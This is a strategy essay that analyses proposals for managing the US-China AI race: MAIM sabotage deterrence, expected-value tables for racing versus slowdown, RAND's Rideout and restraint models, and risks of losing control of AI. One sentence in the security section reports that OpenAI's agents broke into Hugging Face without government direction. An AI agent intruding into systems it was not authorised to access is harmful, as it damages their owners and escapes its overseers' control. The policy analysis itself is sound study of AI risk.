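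Delaney thinks the strategic case for Chinese sabotage is strong, but that Beijing may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start. He considers methods ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country, and thinks the more extreme methods are much less likely. Missile strikes are especially dangerous because China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear in flight.

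He supports the third claim by arguing that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. A president could also justify a halt by citing safety concerns, which would look less like surrender, and China might agree to stop as well. But China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so Washington might not believe the next one.

Delaney describes 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but his second claim already includes a delay of that length. By his own definitions, the chance of the delay is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The 25 per cent figure also leaves out the possibility that the threat is so convincing that the United States never races. China would then have no reason to attack, so the second claim would be false. Delaney recognises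 this possibility but doesn't add it to his total.

### What China expects America to do

Delaney notes that the third claim affects the second, because China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose Beijing thinks a war would be twice as bad as domination, and that it would lose nothing by attacking if Washington backed down. It should then attack if it thinks the chance of Washington backing down is above 50 per cent. If it thinks a war would be four times as bad as domination, the chance must be above 75 per cent. Delaney's 60 per cent would be high enough to justify an attack in the first case but not in the second.

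Anyone who changes the third credence should therefore usually change the second too. Raising the third alone from 60 to 80 per cent increases the product from 25 to 34 per cent. If China noticed America's greater reluctance to fight and became 75 per cent likely to attack, the product would rise to 42 per cent.

A reader who commented on Delaney's post reached about 60 per cent overall, using credences of 90, 95 and 70 per cent. Much of the difference arises because the reader's 95 per cent is for low-level sabotage, mainly cyberattacks, that need not cause a six-month delay. The same reader gave direct strikes only about a 20 per cent chance. Another reader thought 70 per cent was much too high for the first claim, arguing that China's leaders are mostly older party officials who find the idea of superintelligence outlandish, and that confident technology executives can always assure them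 that China is close behind.

The first reader also expected sabotage to stop working within a few years. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. A state could hide a project of that size. So even if MAIM works at first, a government should ask what it would do with the time it gains.

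### Three futures

A government might think MAIM unlikely to work and still want to improve its chances. Delaney compares three possible outcomes. In the first, sabotage leads to a nuclear war between the United States and China. In the second, they negotiate a long joint slowdown. In the third, China doesn't use sabotage and the United States races to superintelligence alone. How good the last two are depends on the chance of solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and on the value of the world that follows.

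Delaney leaves readers to supply their own values. For illustration, suppose a world led by one state with aligned superintelligence is worth 1, a world shared between the two powers is worth 0.8, and a world after nuclear war or failed alignment is worth 0. Suppose also that alignment succeeds with probability 0.8 if development is slow and 0.5 if it is fast.

Racing is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a slowdown is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If supporting deterrence leads to war with probability w and otherwise to a slowdown, it is the better policy when

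0.64 × (1 − w) > 0.5,

which means that w must be below about 22 per cent. The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Value of racing | Value of a slowdown | Deterrence is better if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.50 | 0.64 | 22% |
| Fast alignment succeeds with probability 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | Never better |
| A world after war is worth 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 41% |
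| A shared world is worth 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Never better |
| A world led by the winner is worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 61% |
| The race itself has a 10% chance of causing war | 0.45 | 0.64 | 30% |

In the second row, racing is better even if deterrence carries no risk of war. The recommendation reverses at a 0.64 chance that fast alignment succeeds, and nobody can measure that chance closely enough to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7. It also reverses if the shared world is worth less than 0.625. *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's chapter in favour of racing in *Situational Awareness*, treats the survival of the free world as the stake in the race. A reader who agrees with it might well value a world shared with the Chinese Communist Party at less than 0.625.

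The fifth row is closer to how the Chinese government might see an American-led world. A Chinese government with these values would accept almost three times as much risk of war as an American one with the starting values, even if the two agreed about every technical question.

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, a far more pessimistic view of alignment than the starting values reflect. If fast alignment had a 10 per cent chance of success and slow alignment 50 per cent, deterrence would be better at any chance of war below 75 per cent. They also think the risk of war is high, whether countries sabotage each other or the American government races for dominance. Including a risk of war in the race can reverse the advice again. If fast alignment has a 65 per cent chance of success and the race has a 10 per cent chance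 of causing war, deterrence is better if its own chance of causing war is below about 9 per cent.

Barnett and Scher prefer an internationally agreed halt, which they rate as having a low risk of war and a low risk of loss of control. They concede that it would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy, since somebody would still have to decide how and when to resume.

### When deterrence only half works

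The comparison so far assumes that deterrence brings either a slowdown or a war. In the earlier sabotage game, the rival's attack could also fail to stop the leader from racing. With the starting values, a slowdown is worth 0.14 more than a race, and a war is worth 0.5 less. Deterrence must therefore add at least 3.6 percentage points to the chance of a slowdown for each point it adds to the risk of war. If the chance of a slowdown is only Delaney's 25 per cent, the risk of war has to be below 7 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when a slowdown and a war are the only possible outcomes.

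That calculation understates the case for deterrence in one respect, because it compares deterrence with an unopposed race. Washington can't choose an unopposed race, since Beijing decides whether to attack. It can only choose between policies that change the odds of an attack. In the next example, the United States can accept mutual vulnerability or resist it.

| American policy | Slowdown | War | Race continues | Expected value |
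|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept mutual vulnerability | 25% | 10% | 65% | 0.485 |
| Resist, with little effect on the risk of war | 10% | 8% | 82% | 0.474 |
| Resist, with a large effect on the risk of war | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0.504 |

Resisting is better only if it reduces the risk of war below about 6 per cent. Critics most need to answer this part of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. If the risk comes mainly from the race, rejecting MAIM will not remove much of it.

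### Policies that change sign

Each of the five policies below becomes harmful if an assumption behind it changes. Some other disagreements affect only how much a government should spend on a policy. Delaney gives separate lists of advice for people who prefer MAIM and people who prefer an American race, and takes much of the first list from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of hardening, secrecy and threatened retaliation as an alternative to MAIM, though they call it risky and don't endorse it.

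| Policy | What decides whether it helps | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening data centres | Whether sabotage is a greater danger than the projects it could stop | Frelinger and Mueller; Mazarr | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| The strongest security for model weights | Whether defences can stop criminals and still let rival states in | The alternative that Wildeford and Delaney describe, through its reliance on secrecy | Hendrycks and colleagues |
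| Building data centres in remote places | Whether it is good for sabotage to be less likely to start a war | Hendrycks and colleagues | Nobody named here, but it works against a strategy of making attacks too dangerous |
| Pledging retaliation for sabotage | Whether the rival would believe the pledge, and whether stopping sabotage is desirable | The alternative that Wildeford and Delaney describe | The commenter who defended MAIM below their article |
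| Raising the rival's awareness of the danger | Whether the rival comes to fear losing control of AI or being dominated | Delaney, for people who prefer MAIM; Barnett and Scher, as part of building support for a halt | Clark sees the risk that alarmed governments will attack |

**Hardening.** The commenter who defended MAIM suggests that states might agree to keep their chips concentrated even after technology lets them disperse the chips. Barnett and Scher ask whether states could ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. A ban would be much easier to negotiate before anyone had built such a data centre. An undecided government can't safely compromise by hardening its projects a little, because in the sabotage game modest hardening could provoke an attack and fail to stop it.

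**Security.** Barnett and Scher agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to stop terrorists but not rival states. That level exists only while states are much better at hacking than everyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any government directing them. If criminals can obtain similar agents, the defences needed to stop those criminals might also shut out most states. Governments would then want the strongest security they could get, whatever they thought of MAIM.

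Remote siting can undermine deterrence by making attacks less dangerous. In the sabotage game with a 40 per cent chance of success, the threat of sabotage stopped the leader from racing when the risk of war was 8 per cent. If remote siting reduced that risk to 5 per cent, the rival would attack and the leader would race anyway. The policy may still be justified because fewer people would die in an attack, but its supporters can't assume that it also makes deterrence more stable.

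If Beijing considered war twice as bad as domination, a pledge to retaliate would deter it from attacking if the pledge lowered its estimate of the chance of America backing down from 60 to 45 per cent. Delaney recommends such a pledge to people who prefer an American race and to those who strongly object to China controlling a large part of the future. For someone who thinks a slowdown is the only way to avoid losing control of AI, deterring the attack would be a disaster.

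**Awareness.** What a rival learns matters as much as how alarmed it becomes. As in the sabotage game, fear of an accident supports deterrence more reliably than fear of domination, which also shows the rival what it could gain by winning and may lead it to race. Briefings for Chinese officials are therefore safer if they concentrate on loss of control rather than on what the winner could do with superintelligence, although it would be hard to explain loss of control without hinting at the winner's power.

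### AGI Rideout

Several RAND researchers have looked for a strategy that doesn't depend on predicting how the race will go. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly.

The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller explains that "riding out" an attack meant having forces resilient enough that a government didn't have to respond immediately. Frelinger says this resilience made mistakes and misunderstandings less dangerous in the nuclear standoff. Mueller and Frelinger compare the AI race to shooting river rapids that nobody has mapped, where the first aim is to keep the boat upright.

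Rideout has an advantage over MAIM when evidence is poor. A false alarm about a rival's project could cause a war under MAIM, but under Rideout it would mostly waste money. If a countermeasure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, it is worth building whenever the chance of needing it is above 5 per cent. In the earlier example, by contrast, the rival had to be 40 per cent sure that a forbidden project existed before an attack was worthwhile.

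The anonymous blog post *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026) makes several objections to the strategy but offers little evidence for them, so readers have to judge them by their reasoning.

- AI that improves itself could open a gap faster than a resilient country could adapt, so riding out the transition might only postpone defeat.
- Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but they also propose a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous AI applications in time.
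- China might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- Extra sites, backup systems and new agencies could be expensive and slow down American research, although the strategy's authors describe it as relatively cheap.

The objection about intelligence is the weakest. A government that misses a breakthrough inside a company can still notice a rival covering the seabed with sensors. The objection about speed is much stronger. If the leader gains forty months of progress in four months, a rival that needs a year to develop a countermeasure will be too late. Rideout works best if no state can gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly, so it still depends on a prediction about how AI will develop.

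Rideout also does little to reduce the danger of losing control. Suppose it prevents war completely but doesn't slow development, so alignment succeeds with probability 0.5. If Rideout produces a shared world, it is worth 0.4, and deterrence is better if it has less than a 37.5 per cent chance of causing war. If Rideout lets the leader win without a war, it is worth 0.5, and the limit is again 22 per cent. A government that thought fast alignment was nearly as likely to succeed as slow alignment would have much less reason to prefer deterrence.

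### Mutual restraint

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, that adds diplomacy to resilience. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, try to learn as much as possible about each other's progress, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The largest part of the plan is general resilience, including better cybersecurity, training for the public, and preparing essential services to run during disruptions.

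Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. A system that excels at programming might help much less with biology, and even a major discovery takes years of testing and manufacturing to become useful. No single moment would then give one state complete dominance. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate incidents, such as an engineered disease, a cyberattack on essential services or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Threatening China's data centres would do little about most of these.

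He acknowledges that his argument would be much weaker if a single profound threshold appeared, or if leaders believed one was coming. Hendrycks and Khoja think the automated AI research loop could be such a threshold.

Parts of Mazarr's plan also conflict. He wants the United States to reassure China through openness, but he also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the US AI industry to protect them from attack. If China does the same, both countries will know less about each other when they need to know more. Continued US investment creates a similar problem, because China may mistake a programme meant to keep America from falling behind for one meant to win.

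RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, uses a game-theoretic model to suggest when restraint could last. In the model, two states first decide how closely to supervise their own AI companies. Until AGI arrives, they then choose repeatedly whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Sytsma and Moon find that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but only detection can deter a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first. As in the earlier repeated game, the threat of punishment weakens as AGI seems closer.

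Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating would gain a state 10 points, the other side has a 60 per cent chance of catching it, and punishment would lose it 5 points a year until AGI arrives. With ten years left, the expected punishment is 30 points and the state complies. With three years left, it is 9 and the state cheats. A 20-point penalty that still mattered after AGI arrived would raise the expected punishment from 9 to 21, and the state would comply again. Sytsma and Moon recommend developing such penalties early, while ordinary punishment can still support them. But the state that wins the race might be able to ignore the penalty, which was also the main weakness of promises not to dominate others.

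Cooperation may be easier if catastrophe becomes more likely the longer the race lasts. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to his model, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. If each year of racing carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the chance over ten years would be about 40 per cent. The incidents that Mazarr expects might make this danger more obvious to both governments than a warning about superintelligence would.

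### The value of waiting

Matt Chessen's RAND presentation *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) compares seven basic strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. He argues that each relies on unresolved assumptions and can go wrong in its own way. He recommends that the United States keep its options open, because committing too early or too late could remove some of them.

The scenario model can show what waiting might be worth. Suppose fast alignment is equally likely to have a 30 or a 70 per cent chance of success, and deterrence has a 15 per cent chance of causing war. A government that chooses now should support deterrence, which is worth 0.544, because racing is worth only 0.5 on average. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would race if the chance was 70 per cent and support deterrence if it was 30 per cent, which would be worth 0.622 on average.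 Even if the delay raised the chance of war under deterrence to 20 per cent, waiting would still be worth 0.606.

Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives while the government can still use it. Companies are already choosing where to build data centres and how well to protect them. A data centre built near a city will stay there, and a country that leaves its model weights poorly protected for a year can't recover any copies stolen in that time. Keeping every option open may also be impossible, because preparing a hardened site in case the United States needs to race could convince China that the race has begun.

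### Do the robust measures always help?

Delaney recommends three measures to people on both sides of the argument: research into verification, research into alignment and robustness, and efforts to make the American government take AI risks more seriously. Each can do harm under some assumptions, though all three look sensible.

Verification research is a safe choice for a government that might accept a slowdown under some conditions. It provides the means to enforce a pause, and a government that never wants one loses little more than the research money. Sytsma and Moon favour methods that don't expose sensitive information, which would reduce the danger of helping a saboteur. But the research is a poor choice for a state determined to race while keeping its rivals uncertain, because it could help those rivals identify the state's dangerous projects more reliably.

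Alignment research improves the prospects of both a race and a slowdown, and Delaney points out that it could also shorten any pause the world needed. If it raised the chance of success by five percentage points in each case, racing would be worth 0.55 and a slowdown 0.68. The highest risk of war worth accepting to get a slowdown would then fall from 22 to 19 per cent, which would slightly strengthen the case for racing.

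Alignment research could do harm if governments responded by taking more risks. Suppose only fear of an accident keeps the leader from racing, and the world is heading for a slowdown with an expected value of 0.64. If research raises the chance of fast alignment from 0.5 to 0.6 and the leader starts racing as a result, the expected value falls to 0.6. This is a reason to watch how governments use the results, but hardly a reason to stop the research. If a race is likely anyway, less alignment research would make it more dangerous.

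The effect of the third measure depends most on how people carry it out. Delaney hopes that a better-informed government would monitor and regulate its AI companies more closely. But that government might also conclude that superintelligence is too valuable to leave to a rival, take control of the companies and race harder. Barnett and Scher rate an American government project as carrying a high risk of both loss of control and war. Warnings about accidents are more likely to help under a wide range of assumptions than warnings about losing to China.

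Domestic oversight is a more specific version of the same measure. RAND's recommendations include registers of computing power, licences, audits of facilities and compulsory incident reports, which Sytsma and Moon describe as "security architecture, not just regulation". They argue that a state can't prove its compliance to a rival if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. They would even consider helping a rival build its oversight, because the more reluctant side limits how feasible an agreement is. Domestic oversight would also be useful in a race, since the government could find out sooner whether its own companies had lost control of an AI system.

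A rival that stole a detailed register of chips could use it as a target list, and a secret register would do little to reassure other countries. Incident reports are less useful for targeting. They would also help the US government answer accurately when another country asks whether an American company's AI has just attacked it.
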